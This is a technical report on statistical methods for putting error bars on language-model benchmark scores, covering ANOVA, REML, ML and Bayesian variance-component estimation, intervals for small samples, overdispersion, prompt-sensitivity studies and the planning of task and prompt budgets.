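The first term penalises variances that are too large, and the second penalises variances too small to explain the spread of the scores.

ML estimates of variance tend to be too low because they measure the spread around a fitted mean, which is always closer to the data than the true mean is. For a single sample, ML divides the sum of squares by $n$ instead of $n-1$. Corbeil and Searle (1976), in *Restricted Maximum Likelihood (REML) Estimation of Variance Components in the Mixed Model*, split the likelihood into two parts and maximised only the part that doesn't involve the fixed effects (here just $\mu$). In the nested model, REML adds $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{V}^{-1}\mathbf{1})$ to the expression above.

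For the running data, the three methods give:

| Method | Between tasks | Between prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANOVA | 0.0291 | 0.0085 | 0.177 |
| REML | 0.0274 | 0.0086 | 0.177 |
| ML | 0.0183 | 0.0087 | 0.177 |

REML and ANOVA nearly agree, but ML's between-task estimate is a third lower than REML's. Using the ML estimate would reduce the standard error of the equal-task mean from 0.097 to 0.084.

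REML is a better choice than ML for an error bar, because bias matters more there than mean squared error, but ML can have the smaller mean squared error. *On the inefficiency of the restricted maximum likelihood* compares the two methods algebraically for balanced data with one level of groups. With four tasks and negligible noise in the task means, ML's estimate is 25% too low on average, but its mean squared error is about a third smaller than REML's.

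In balanced data, REML usually gives exactly the ANOVA estimates. Writing $\lambda_l$ for the expected value of mean square $l$, the quantity that REML minimises is

$$-2\log L_R = \text{constant} + \sum_l \nu_l\left(\log\lambda_l + \frac{MS_l}{\lambda_l}\right)$$

Each term is smallest when $\lambda_l = MS_l$, which is also the method-of-moments solution. Corbeil and Searle state that this agreement holds for many, if not all, balanced designs.

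The two methods differ when a moment estimate is negative, because REML restricts variances to zero or more. If the prompt mean square is smaller than the within-prompt mean square, REML sets the between-prompt variance to zero and combines the two sums of squares into one estimate of $\sigma_e^2$. Truncating a negative ANOVA estimate to zero is less consistent, because it leaves the other components unchanged. With suites added to the running data, for example, ANOVA gave −0.008 between suites and 0.035 between tasks. REML gives zero between suites and 0.0274 between tasks, the same between-task estimate as a fit without suites.

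### Bayesian estimation and partial pooling

A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value is before we see the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, up to a constant. For hierarchical models, software usually draws thousands of values from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The middle 95% of the draws span a 95% credible interval. If the model and prior are right, the true value lies inside this interval with 95% probability.

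In a Bayesian fit, the prior for a variance allows only positive values, so no draw is negative and the estimate is not exactly zero. A REML estimate can be zero.

Both approaches can improve the estimates for individual tasks by partial pooling, which moves each task's score towards the overall mean. If $v_i$ is the variance of the noise in task $i$'s mean, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i = w_i\,\bar y_i + (1-w_i)\,\hat\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+v_i}$$

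With the REML components, Task 2 keeps 67% of its distance from the overall mean and Task 3 keeps 84%, because Task 3 has four times as many responses. Their estimates move from 0.40 to 0.48 and from 0.85 to 0.81. (For Task 3, the calculation also reweights the three prompts.)

REML also changes the overall mean. It weights each task by $1/(\sigma_a^2+v_i)$, which gives 0.637 with a standard error of 0.096. This is slightly above the equal-task mean of 0.625 and well below the pooled mean of 0.719. Like the pooled mean, the REML mean is biased if task size is related to difficulty.

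If REML estimates $\sigma_a^2$ as zero, every $w_i$ is zero and all tasks get the same estimate. A Bayesian fit instead averages over the plausible values of $\sigma_a^2$, which is an advantage when there are few tasks.

### How much do ANOVA estimators lose?

*Monte Carlo Comparison of ANOVA, MIVQUE, REML, and ML Estimators of Variance Components* (Swallow and Monahan, 1984) tested the estimators on simulated data with one level of groups and unequal group sizes. It set negative estimates to zero and compared the estimators' bias and mean squared error.

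ANOVA did well unless the data were seriously unbalanced and the between-group variance also exceeded the within-group variance. ML was excellent when the between-group variance was less than half the within-group variance. One round of MIVQUE starting from the ANOVA estimates was adequate, so continuing to REML was unnecessary. MIVQUE starting from a between-group variance of zero was the method to avoid, because it estimated both components poorly once the between-group variance reached the within-group variance, even with mild imbalance.

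These thresholds don't transfer directly to benchmarks, whose larger groups have less noise in their means. Suppose a benchmark has one task with 1,000 responses and nine with 50 each, a response variance of 0.18 and no prompt effects. If the between-task variance is 0.03, the ANOVA estimate has about twice the sampling variance of an estimate that weights the task means equally, because ANOVA relies too heavily on the big task. If the between-task variance is only 0.002, the ANOVA estimate's sampling variance is about a fifth smaller than the other's.

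REML adjusts the weights to suit the data, so it avoids both mistakes without the analyst having to know which case applies. There is little to gain in the running data, because the largest task is only four times the size of the smallest.

ANOVA is most at risk of doing badly when a model attempts hard problems repeatedly. The model often solves a given problem every time or never, so the variance between problems can exceed the variance between attempts. ANOVA can then do badly if some problems also have far more attempts than others.

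### When the fit fails

The ANOVA estimators are closed formulas, so they always give an estimate, which is unbiased under the nested model even if the data aren't normal. REML and ML search for a maximum, and the search can fail. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how evenly language models perform across languages, used a Bayesian model partly because ML software frequently failed to converge on its sparse data. Such failures are rare on better-behaved data, and in Messing's simulations REML converged more than 99% of the time.

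Bayesian fits can also fail. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) ran 182 Bayesian fits with four chains each. Of these, 181 passed the usual checks, 14 of them only after a longer run. The study excluded the remaining fit because its $\hat R$ was 1.45. This statistic compares the spread between chains with the spread within them and should be close to 1.

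A fit can also converge even when the model is not the one the analyst intended. A guide to analysing language-model evaluations, from the tidyverse family of R packages, describes a heavy-tailed prior for the effects of individual questions. Its code instead assigns that prior to the class `Intercept`, which in this software means the cut-points between score categories. The question effects therefore keep their default normal distribution, and running ten chains of 10,000 steps would not reveal the mismatch.

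For intervals, the number of groups matters more than whether the fit uses likelihood or moments. Cisewski and Hannig note that the usual REML-based intervals also have coverage below the nominal level in small samples.

### Scores of 0 and 1

REML with normal errors treats a right-or-wrong score as if it could take any value. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) models the probability $p$ that each response is right, with task and prompt effects added on the logit, or log-odds, scale, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Predicted probabilities then stay between 0 and 1, and the variance of each response correctly depends on its probability of being right.

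Keller and colleagues fitted GLMMs to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions were similar to those from simpler methods, but had narrower intervals. NIST attributes the gain in precision to additional assumptions, so the gain depends on the GLMM being well specified.

The logit stretches the ends of the probability scale. Going from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the log-odds, while going from 97% to 99% adds 1.12. The share of variance at each level therefore depends on which scale is used. In Messing's safety data, three AI judges decided whether 141 responses were safe, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe". The interaction between item and judge, meaning that judges disagree about particular items, accounts for 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the logit scale.

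The ranking of the components can differ between the probability and logit scales, although Messing concludes that it is preserved. In one data set, only the largest component keeps its rank. The residual is second on the probability scale, at 28.5%, but falls to 1.8% on the logit scale, behind two other components. In a second data set, where judges compared pairs of texts, the largest component also differs. It is the residual on the probability scale, at 39.8%, and the item-by-judge interaction on the logit scale, at 37.5%.

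The 87% also rests on very little information. A logit model fixes the residual variance at $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29. If that is 1.8% of the total, the item-by-judge variance must be about 159, a standard deviation of nearly 13 on the log-odds scale. One standard deviation above a 50% success rate is then a success rate of 99.9997%. When the verdicts on an item are unanimous, the data can't distinguish a success rate of 99.9% from one of 99.9997%, so the assumed normal distribution largely determines how extreme the estimates for such items are.

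This makes variance shares from near-saturated benchmarks hard to interpret. Suppose task difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. If a model gets 50% on a typical task, its success rates on tasks one standard deviation harder and easier are 27% and 73%. If it gets 97%, those rates are 92% and 99%. The between-task variance has almost disappeared on the probability scale, though the tasks differ in difficulty as much as before. Components estimated from an older model therefore can't be used to calculate the error bar for a much better model.

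An error bar on the average score should still be on the probability scale, because the score is. A logit model can also produce this error bar, but only after averaging the predicted success rates over tasks and prompts. Converting the mean log-odds back to a percentage gives the success rate on a typical task, which is a different quantity. Messing considers the linear model adequate for success rates between about 30% and 70%, and his simulations didn't test rates above 90%.

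ANOVA breaks down when every score is perfect. If a model got all 160 responses right, every mean square and every standard error would be zero. Four perfect tasks are some evidence that new tasks would also be easy, but they don't make it certain.

### Intervals with few questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, studied the same failure for ordinary intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 20 questions, such an interval extends past 100% for any score above 84%, except a perfect score, where it has zero width. The second prompt of Task 3, with 18 of 20 right, has an interval of 0.77 to 1.03.

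They recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With a uniform prior, the success rate after $S$ right answers out of $n$ has a beta posterior with parameters $1+S$ and $1+n-S$. For 18 out of 20, both intervals run from 0.70 to 0.97. For 20 out of 20, both have a lower limit of about 0.84.

To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 data sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also covered it too rarely in small samples, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage.

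They then grouped the questions into tasks. Each task had its own success rate $\theta_t$, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate $\theta$:

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta))$$

The correlation between two responses in the same task is $1/(d+1)$, so a small $d$ means that tasks differ greatly from one another. Of the methods compared, which included clustered standard errors with normal critical values, only a Bayesian fit of this model had the right coverage at every sample size.

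The test favoured the Bayesian method, however, because the simulation drew the true values from the same prior that the analysis used, which guarantees that exact Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew true success rates from other distributions, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as the CLT's. They knew of no readily available frequentist method for clustered data and didn't test small-sample corrections such as a t critical value. Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval, published later, is another alternative.

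The default prior for $d$, which is exponential with mean 1, favors strong clustering. In the running data, the estimated correlation within tasks is about 0.14, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 6, and the prior probability of a value that large is only 0.2%. On a benchmark like this one, the prior would push the estimated correlation up and widen the interval. Erring in that direction is safer, but an analyst should know about this assumption when using the default.

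Some software reports no statistics when there is too little data. For example, the evalstats package, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), requires at least 15 items.

### Hierarchical models of benchmark scores

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework for nested benchmark data, with software from the UK AI Security Institute. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44 to 49) and 84% for reasoning (83 to 85). The overall estimate was midway between the two, whereas the mean over all questions would be about 78% because most of them test reasoning.

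Luettgau and colleagues compare conventional error bars of one standard error with 95% Bayesian intervals, which makes the conventional ones look much narrower. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives intervals of about 44 to 50% for coding and 83 to 85% for reasoning, almost exactly the Bayesian results. With thousands of questions per domain, the hierarchical model hardly changes the error bars for each one, but it matters for the overall score, which averages only two domains.

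They also propose calling two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because a model tested on very few questions has a wide interval, which could contain many others simply because information is missing. A better check is whether the interval for the difference between the models excludes every gap large enough to matter.

A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared the framework with naive intervals, an item bootstrap and a cluster bootstrap. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap estimates. Stability is useful, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even when the prior is wrong.

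### More variation than a binomial model allows

If a model makes $m$ independent attempts at a problem, each with success probability $p$, the number of successes has a binomial distribution with variance $mp(1-p)$. Real results often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. Luettgau and colleagues collected 11,650 attempts at the 165 problems of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and found that most problems had success rates of 0 or 1.

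A beta-binomial model allows for this by drawing the success probability itself from a beta distribution with mean $p$ and concentration $\kappa$. The variance becomes

$$mp(1-p)\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\kappa+1}$$

With ten attempts and $\rho = 0.5$, the beta-binomial variance is 5.5 times the binomial variance. $\rho$ is the same within-group correlation that ANOVA measures, so it also has a moment estimator. The beta-binomial also assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, which can be U-shaped, as needed to fit the GAIA results.

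*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) combines it with a Rasch model, which predicts success from an agent's ability minus a task's difficulty. The extra parameter markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, and on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. The agents' ranking barely changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

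*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, supports this independently. It compared statistical models by how well they predicted held-out results. The beta-binomial model beat the binomial one by 155 points of log predictive density, with a standard error of 21. Letting vulnerabilities also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones did not improve the predictions.

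In both studies, part of the extra variation is probably a model-by-task component, which a single ability score can't capture. An analyst who treats repeated attempts as independent would miss it, whether or not the fit is Bayesian.

### What the prior decides with four tasks

A prior has little influence on a success rate estimated from hundreds of responses, but it can largely determine the estimate of between-task variance, because four tasks provide only three degrees of freedom.

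We can see this by fitting a simple hierarchical model to the four task scores in the running data. The model ignores prompts and treats each task's log-odds as normal. We fit it with three priors for the between-task standard deviation. Two are half-normal, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, and the third is uniform over all positive values.

| Prior for the between-task standard deviation | Posterior median (log-odds) | 95% interval | 95% interval for success on a typical task |
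|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.31 | 60% to 77% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.87 | 0.32 to 1.9 | 39% to 85% |
| Uniform | 1.25 | 0.40 to 6.8 | 15% to 95% |

The same 160 responses give an error bar of 17 points or 80 points, depending on the prior. The first prior puts 95% probability on a standard deviation below 0.2, which is only four or five percentage points for success rates near 65%. That is hard to defend when the four tasks scored between 40% and 85%. The uniform prior gives too much weight to very large differences, and with only two tasks it wouldn't produce a valid posterior. The middle prior is the most reasonable of the three for these data.

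Luettgau and colleagues use such a tight prior in their first two examples, a half-normal with scale 0.1 for the differences between domains, and describe their priors as mildly informative. In the first example, coding and reasoning are 1.78 apart in log-odds, which gives a standard deviation of 1.26. With only two domains, the prior pulls the most probable standard deviation down to about 0.35. Their interval for the overall score is still wide, partly because the model adds another random term above the domains. That term is a single draw, so its size comes almost entirely from its own prior.

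Comparing models by how well they predict the data doesn't settle the choice of prior. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) analysed a trial with five tasks, in which some participants could use language models and others only the internet. The study fitted models with and without partial pooling across tasks and chose one with partial pooling by leave-one-out cross-validation. That procedure tests predictions for the five tasks already in the trial, so it gives little information about how much a sixth task might differ from them.

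The best source for the prior is an earlier benchmark with many similar tasks, on which a model of similar ability had similar scores. Without one, it is safer to report the interval under two or three defensible priors. If the intervals differ as much as those in the last two rows of the table, the benchmark has too few tasks to support a precise claim about the wider domain, even with a more elaborate model.

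## What have measured variance components shown about tasks and prompts?

Published variance components could supply such a prior, but they vary widely, with prompts accounting for anywhere from under 1% to about half of the variance. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers varied and what they counted as a prompt effect, so the shares are hard to interpret without knowing each study's design.

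### Intents, paraphrases and responses

Kunievsky and Evans use the design closest to the nested model. They used GPT-4.1 to write 120 estimation questions, 24 on each of five topics such as transport and personal finance. Each question has a blank that 12 phrases can fill. For example, one question asks how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour, and its phrases are times such as mornings, evenings and weekends. Each filled-in version is an intent, which corresponds to a task in the nested model.

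They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English. From 500 paraphrases, they kept the ten that differed most from one another. Five models from the Llama and Gemma families then answered every combination of intent and paraphrase 25 times. Of the 1.8 million planned responses, 1,772,492 were valid.

The score here is the number the model gives, not whether that number is correct. A large intent share is therefore desirable, because a model should give different numbers for a weekday morning and a Sunday evening. On an ordinary benchmark, a large between-task share means only that the model does better on some tasks than on others.

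On average, intents accounted for 38.5% of the variance, paraphrases for 15.7% and repeated responses for 45.8%. Intents accounted for only about 20% in the two smallest models, compared with around 50% in the three larger ones. The shares varied far more between individual questions. Paraphrases accounted for 4% when the smallest Llama model answered an estimation question about bicycles, but for 69% when the larger Gemma model estimated how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events.

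The paper calls its method ANOVA, but the software fits the nested model by REML. That makes little difference here because 98.5% of the planned responses exist, so the design is almost balanced. It matters more that the method subtracts response noise. When Kunievsky and Evans refitted the model with only five responses per combination, the paraphrase share was 15.8%, almost the same as before. Without this subtraction, the variance of the paraphrase means would have been too high by $0.458/25$, or 1.8% of the total variance, with 25 responses, and by 9.2% with five.

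### How far to trust the 15.7%

Kunievsky and Evans computed bootstrap intervals for their variance shares by resampling intents, then paraphrases, then responses, 100 times. Each question has only 12 intents, so we roughly estimate from normal theory that its intent share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Averaging over 120 independent questions would reduce that to about one point for each model, though differences between the questions' true shares would add to it.

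Each question uses the same ten paraphrases for all 12 of its intents, so the design is not quite nested. As with shared templates, this makes the estimate of intent variance too low, here by at most a tenth of the paraphrase variance, or 1.6 points. The bootstrap is affected more because it draws paraphrases separately for each intent, which leaves out the uncertainty from sharing them.

A robustness check by Kunievsky and Evans raises a bigger doubt. They refitted the model under three assumptions about the shape of the responses' distribution and describe the resulting shares as close, but all three refits differ from the main result. The refit with normal distributions, nominally the same model as before, gives 39.2% for intents, 26.6% for paraphrases and 34.2% for responses. The paraphrase share was 15.7% in the main result, and the 11-point difference is far more than sampling error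 in an average of so many questions would explain. It's safer to read the paraphrase share as roughly 16% to 27% than as 15.7%.

The choice of paraphrases raises the share of variance attributed to wording. Ten wordings picked to be as different as possible will spread a model's answers more than ten that users happened to type. Two people also checked 200 of the paraphrases, and one judged that 5% had changed the question's meaning, while the other judged that 9% had. Any resulting change in the answers counts as sensitivity to wording.

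In a smaller experiment, the same five models approved or rejected loans and rated applicants' credit risk from 1 to 5. Variance makes little sense for categories, so Kunievsky and Evans used entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. They estimated it from observed frequencies, without correcting for noise. By a standard approximation, an entropy estimated from $n$ answers in $K$ categories is too low by about $(K-1)/(2n)$. Each paraphrase has only 25 answers, while the ten paraphrases of an intent have 250 in total, so the entropy for a single paraphrase is underestimated by more. Answers therefore look more predictable once we know the paraphrase, even if wording has no effect.

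If answers are spread evenly over the categories, this creates a false wording share of about 3% for loan approval and 4 to 5% for the five-point rating. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that wording can matter more for the rating because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse, but some of the difference may come from this bias.

### Half the variance, from one run per prompt

The highest prompt shares come from *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with the original questions and with 15 kinds of change that should leave the right answer alone. These include typos, missing words, extra spaces or quotation marks, an added persona, and paraphrases. For each model and benchmark, they split the variance of the right-or-wrong scores into two parts:

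$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_{\text{items}}(\text{mean over prompts})}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\text{Mean}_{\text{items}}(\text{variance over prompts})}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

An item adds nothing to the second part if the model gets it right under every prompt, and adds the maximum, 0.25, if the model gets it right half the time. Prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than about a quarter in the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

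With only one run per prompt, the models' inconsistency counts as prompt sensitivity, so Romanou and colleagues call their figure an upper bound. The bound could be very loose. If inconsistency made up half the variance, as Wang found on many benchmarks, the measured prompt share would be about half even if wording had no effect.

The models were probably more consistent than that. Romanou and colleagues assume nearly deterministic decoding, and they ran Claude at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. But the only way to find out how much noise remains is to also run the unchanged prompt 16 times. The variance across those runs can then be subtracted.

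A small error runs in the other direction, because averaging an item over 16 prompts leaves some prompt variance in the item means, and the formula counts that variance as difficulty. Correcting for this would raise a share of 50% to about 53%, so the figure is an upper bound only if rerun noise exceeds this correction.

### A prompt effect of 0.3% or 25%

Romanou and colleagues describe their design as prompts nested within items, but they apply the same prompt changes to every item, so prompts and items are crossed. The share of variance they attribute to prompts therefore combines two effects. A prompt change can raise or lower scores on all items together, or it can make some items easier and others harder without changing the average.

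Their published accuracies let us estimate the shared effect. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the original questions and between 72.2% and 80.1% on the altered ones. Its 16 averages have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, or a variance of 0.00045. Right-or-wrong scores at 77% accuracy have a total variance of about 0.176, so the shared effect is about 0.3% of the total, while the prompt share estimated from the same data is above 25%. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy varied most, the shared effect is about 2% of the total.

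The prompts' tiny share of the variance matters more for an error bar than the items' large share, because adding items doesn't average out differences between prompts. With 10,000 independent items, a score near 77% would have a standard error of 0.4 points from the choice of items, but the choice of one prompt from this set would still move it by 2.1 points.

The size of the shared effect depends heavily on which changes the testers include. Paraphrases lowered Claude's average by at most 0.4 points, while inserting runs of spaces lowered it by 6.5 points. GPT-5 was more sensitive to paraphrasing, losing up to 5.7 points. In the typo setting, every word had a 50% chance of being selected for an error. A company whose users type carefully would want a prompt variance estimated from the paraphrases alone.

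Some of the variation may come from the scoring program, which read only the answer that a model placed inside a special tag. When Romanou and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt and padded the question with quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Random guessing would score about twice that on questions with four or five options, so the model probably gave some answers the program could not read, as well as some wrong ones.

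The prompt share also differed between benchmarks. It exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, whereas item difficulty dominated on the other four. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on these two benchmarks, leaving prompt sensitivity as the main difference between them. But they calculated the variances separately for each model before adding them up, so similarity between models can't raise the share. A likelier cause is that the two benchmarks contain many questions on which the models have low confidence, so changing the prompt easily changes their answers.

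### Do reruns account for 1% or 30%?

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a score varies when the same test is repeated with nothing changed. The researchers ran ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A reasoning strategy is a procedure around the model, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote. They also compared 12 models using direct prompts. They used six benchmarks of 50 to 109 items each, with 30 runs as the standard.

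They divided the variance of the item scores by adding terms to a statistical model in a fixed order: benchmark and system (the strategy or model under test), the interaction of the two, item, the interaction of system and item, repeat, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Repeat accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, while 24.8% and 26.7%, respectively, remained unexplained.

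The repeat term measures only whether a whole run goes better or worse than usual on a benchmark, so its share of about 1% isn't the full contribution of reruns. If one run gets item 5 right and item 9 wrong, and the next does the reverse, the repeat term doesn't capture the difference.

Once the statistical model contains a separate effect for every combination of system and item, all the remaining variation is between runs of the same system on the same item. Rerun variation therefore includes the repeat term, the token term and the remainder, which together account for 31.7% of the variance for strategies and 28.1% for models.

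Even the 1% is partly due to chance. The six benchmarks together have 509 items. If every item varied independently from run to run, the six benchmark averages would still account for about 6/509 of the rerun variation, which is 0.37% of the total for strategies and 0.33% for models. That is roughly a third of the strategies' repeat share and more than half of the models'. This calculation assumes that the published shares are shares of a sum of squares, as a fit in a fixed order implies.

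Rerun noise can still change a ranking. On 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several documents, one strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of comparisons between single runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and in several cases scores were as spread out at zero as at 0.7.

That is a reason not to assume a single run is noise-free, but it doesn't show that the noise in *Brittlebench* was large. The temperature test used search strategies that call the model many times, and some of these strategies are themselves random. Small differences have fewer chances to grow in a single multiple-choice answer.

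### Items at the top, or groups of items?

Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report in *L2-Bench* that differences between tasks accounted for 85 to 92% of the variance of a score. Their benchmark tests how well models help to design English lessons for foreign learners. It has 1,000 tasks, and nine models attempted each one three times.

Each of these "tasks" is a single request, which this report calls an item. Each request has only one wording, so the share combines the request's difficulty with the effect of its phrasing. The share also describes an average of three runs, in which response noise is a third as large as in a single run.

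The calculation leaves noise in the between-task part as well. Let $s$ be the true variance between items and $w$ the noise variance of a three-run mean. The observed variance of the item means is $s + w$, to which Edgell and colleagues add another $w$. Their share is therefore

$$R = \frac{s + w}{s + 2w}$$

A single run has noise $3w$, so the share for single scores is $s/(s+3w)$. Solving for $s$ and substituting it gives a share of 61% when $R$ is 85%, and 78% when $R$ is 92%. The same double counting makes the published standard errors 4 to 8% too large, which is harmless.

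A share of 61 to 78% is still high, probably in part because of how responses are scored. Another model, the judge, checks each response against a list of criteria (about 18 per item in trials of the judge), and the score is the weighted proportion met. Averaging so many verdicts removes much of the noise that a single right-or-wrong score would have.

For the between-task variance of the nested model, the relevant groups are the benchmark's 12 competencies, such as lesson planning and giving feedback. Edgell and colleagues tested each model for differences between competencies and published the $F$ ratios, from which we can compute the ANOVA estimate. The competencies are of roughly equal size, with about 83 items each, so the share of variance between them is

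$$\frac{F - 1}{F - 1 + 83}$$

For Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall, $F$ is 8.82 and the share is 8.6%. For Magistral Small, the weakest, $F$ is 20.97 and the share is 19%. So most of the differences between items in this benchmark lie within competencies.

These shares are also uncertain. The usual normal-theory intervals run from 4 to 23% for Opus and from 10 to 42% for Magistral. Having 1,000 items and 3,000 responses per model doesn't narrow these intervals much, because there are only 12 competencies.

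### Why the shares differ

The published figures answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Source | Units at the top level | Published share | Response noise subtracted? | Intervals for the shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunievsky and Evans | Intents | Paraphrases, 15.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Romanou and colleagues | Items | Prompt changes, from about 25% to half | No | No |
| Potatmitis and colleagues | Benchmarks | Whole-run repeats, 0.6 to 1.2% | No, but up to 30 runs keep it small | No |
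| Edgell and colleagues | Items | Items, 85 to 92% | No | No |

The estimates depend most on how a prompt effect is defined, as the 0.3% and 25% for Claude show. In Kishore's simulated ratings, counting the interactions raises the prompt share from 3.3% to 11.5%.

A component's share of the variance also depends on the other components in the total. Raising the temperature increases response variance and so lowers the prompt share, even if wording matters just as much. If the response variance in Kunievsky and Evans's data were halved and nothing else changed, the paraphrase share would rise from 15.7% to 20.4%. Adding harder and easier tasks to a benchmark would lower the paraphrase share. Shares also depend on whether the probability or logit scale is used, as in Messing's safety data.

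When planning a new benchmark, it is therefore better to reuse a measured variance than a share of the total variance. Someone planning a benchmark for a model like Claude Opus 4.5 could start from the 2.1-point standard deviation between prompts, if the planned prompts vary in similar ways. Knowing only that prompts explain 25% of the variance would not be enough. The standard deviation may be much larger for a weaker model; it was 6.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

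### Error bars and estimators

Of the four studies in the table, only Kunievsky and Evans report uncertainty for the shares. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to compute bootstrap intervals for the drops in accuracy. Edgell and colleagues report intervals for the models' scores, as do Potatmitis and colleagues.

A 2026 study of safety benchmarks and scaffolds (the software through which a model works, for example by calling tools) reported an interval for its generalizability coefficient. The estimate was 0.25, but the interval was wide, from 0 to 0.88, because the study had only four benchmarks. The data are therefore compatible with scores that don't generalize to other benchmarks at all and with scores that generalize well. Without the interval, a reader would probably take 0.25 as evidence of poor reliability.

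None of the four studies used a moment estimator designed for unequal counts. Kunievsky and Evans used REML, which handles unequal counts, though they had little need for this. Romanou and colleagues had a complete grid of items and prompts for each benchmark, so a balanced two-way ANOVA of the same data would have separated the shared prompt effect from the rest. Potatmitis and colleagues had benchmarks of unequal size and added their terms in sequence, as Henderson's Method 3 does, but they reported only the shares and did not solve for variance components. Kotawala's one-way ANOVA of paired differences on MMLU-Pro comes closest to the classical method, but it has no level for prompts.

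## How many tasks, prompts and repeats does a trustworthy error bar need?

Someone planning a benchmark can use variance components to decide how many tasks, prompts and responses to pay for. With $I$ tasks, $J$ prompts per task and $n$ responses per prompt, the variance of the mean score over the wider domain is, as before,

$$V = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJn}$$

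Suppose the builders of the kitchen benchmark want a standard error of 0.03, which gives an interval of about six points either way. $V$ can then be at most 0.0009. The ANOVA estimate of the between-task variance is 0.0291, so the first term alone requires $0.0291/0.0009 = 32.3$ tasks. They therefore need at least 33 tasks, however many prompts and responses they add.

### Splitting a budget

Let a task cost $c_a$, a prompt $c_b$ and a response $c_e$. The total cost is

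$$T = I\,(c_a + Jc_b + Jn\,c_e)$$

Doubling the number of tasks halves $V$ and doubles $T$, so the product $VT$ doesn't depend on $I$. Setting its derivatives with respect to $J$ and $Jn$ to zero gives the best numbers of prompts and responses:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_a^2}\cdot\frac{c_a}{c_b}}, \qquad n = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_b}{c_e}}$$

The budget or the target variance then determines $I$. Headrick and Zumbo (2005) trace this kind of calculation to a 1955 paper by Brooks on two levels of sampling. Cochran's 1977 textbook extended it to three levels.

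Suppose a new task costs \$100 to design, a prompt costs \$5, and a response costs \$2, including the cost of writing a new item for it. The formulas give 2.4 prompts per task and 7.2 responses per prompt. Using two prompts per task with nine responses each comes within 1% of the minimum cost for the same precision. With that design, a standard error of 0.03 takes about 48 tasks and \$7,000. Reaching it with only 33 tasks would take more than 50 prompts and about 400 responses per task, at more than five times the cost.

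Johnson, Lundman and Hamilton (1993), in *Efficient sampling designs for microbial processes*, applied the same formulas to bacteria counts. Each day they took three samples from a reactor, filtered three subsamples of each, and counted the bacteria in ten microscope fields per filter. The formulas gave 0.29 as the best number of subsamples, so they used one filter per sample. For the same money they could take 22 samples with two counts each, which by their estimates would cut the variance of the mean by 80%.

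With the variance components from the running example, the best number of prompts per task, $J$, falls below one if adding a task takes less than about 3.4 times the resources of adding a prompt. One prompt per task is then enough to estimate the mean, but not the prompt variance.

All of this assumes that each task has its own prompts. Templates shared between tasks add a term that only more templates can reduce.

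### If the between-task variance is wrong

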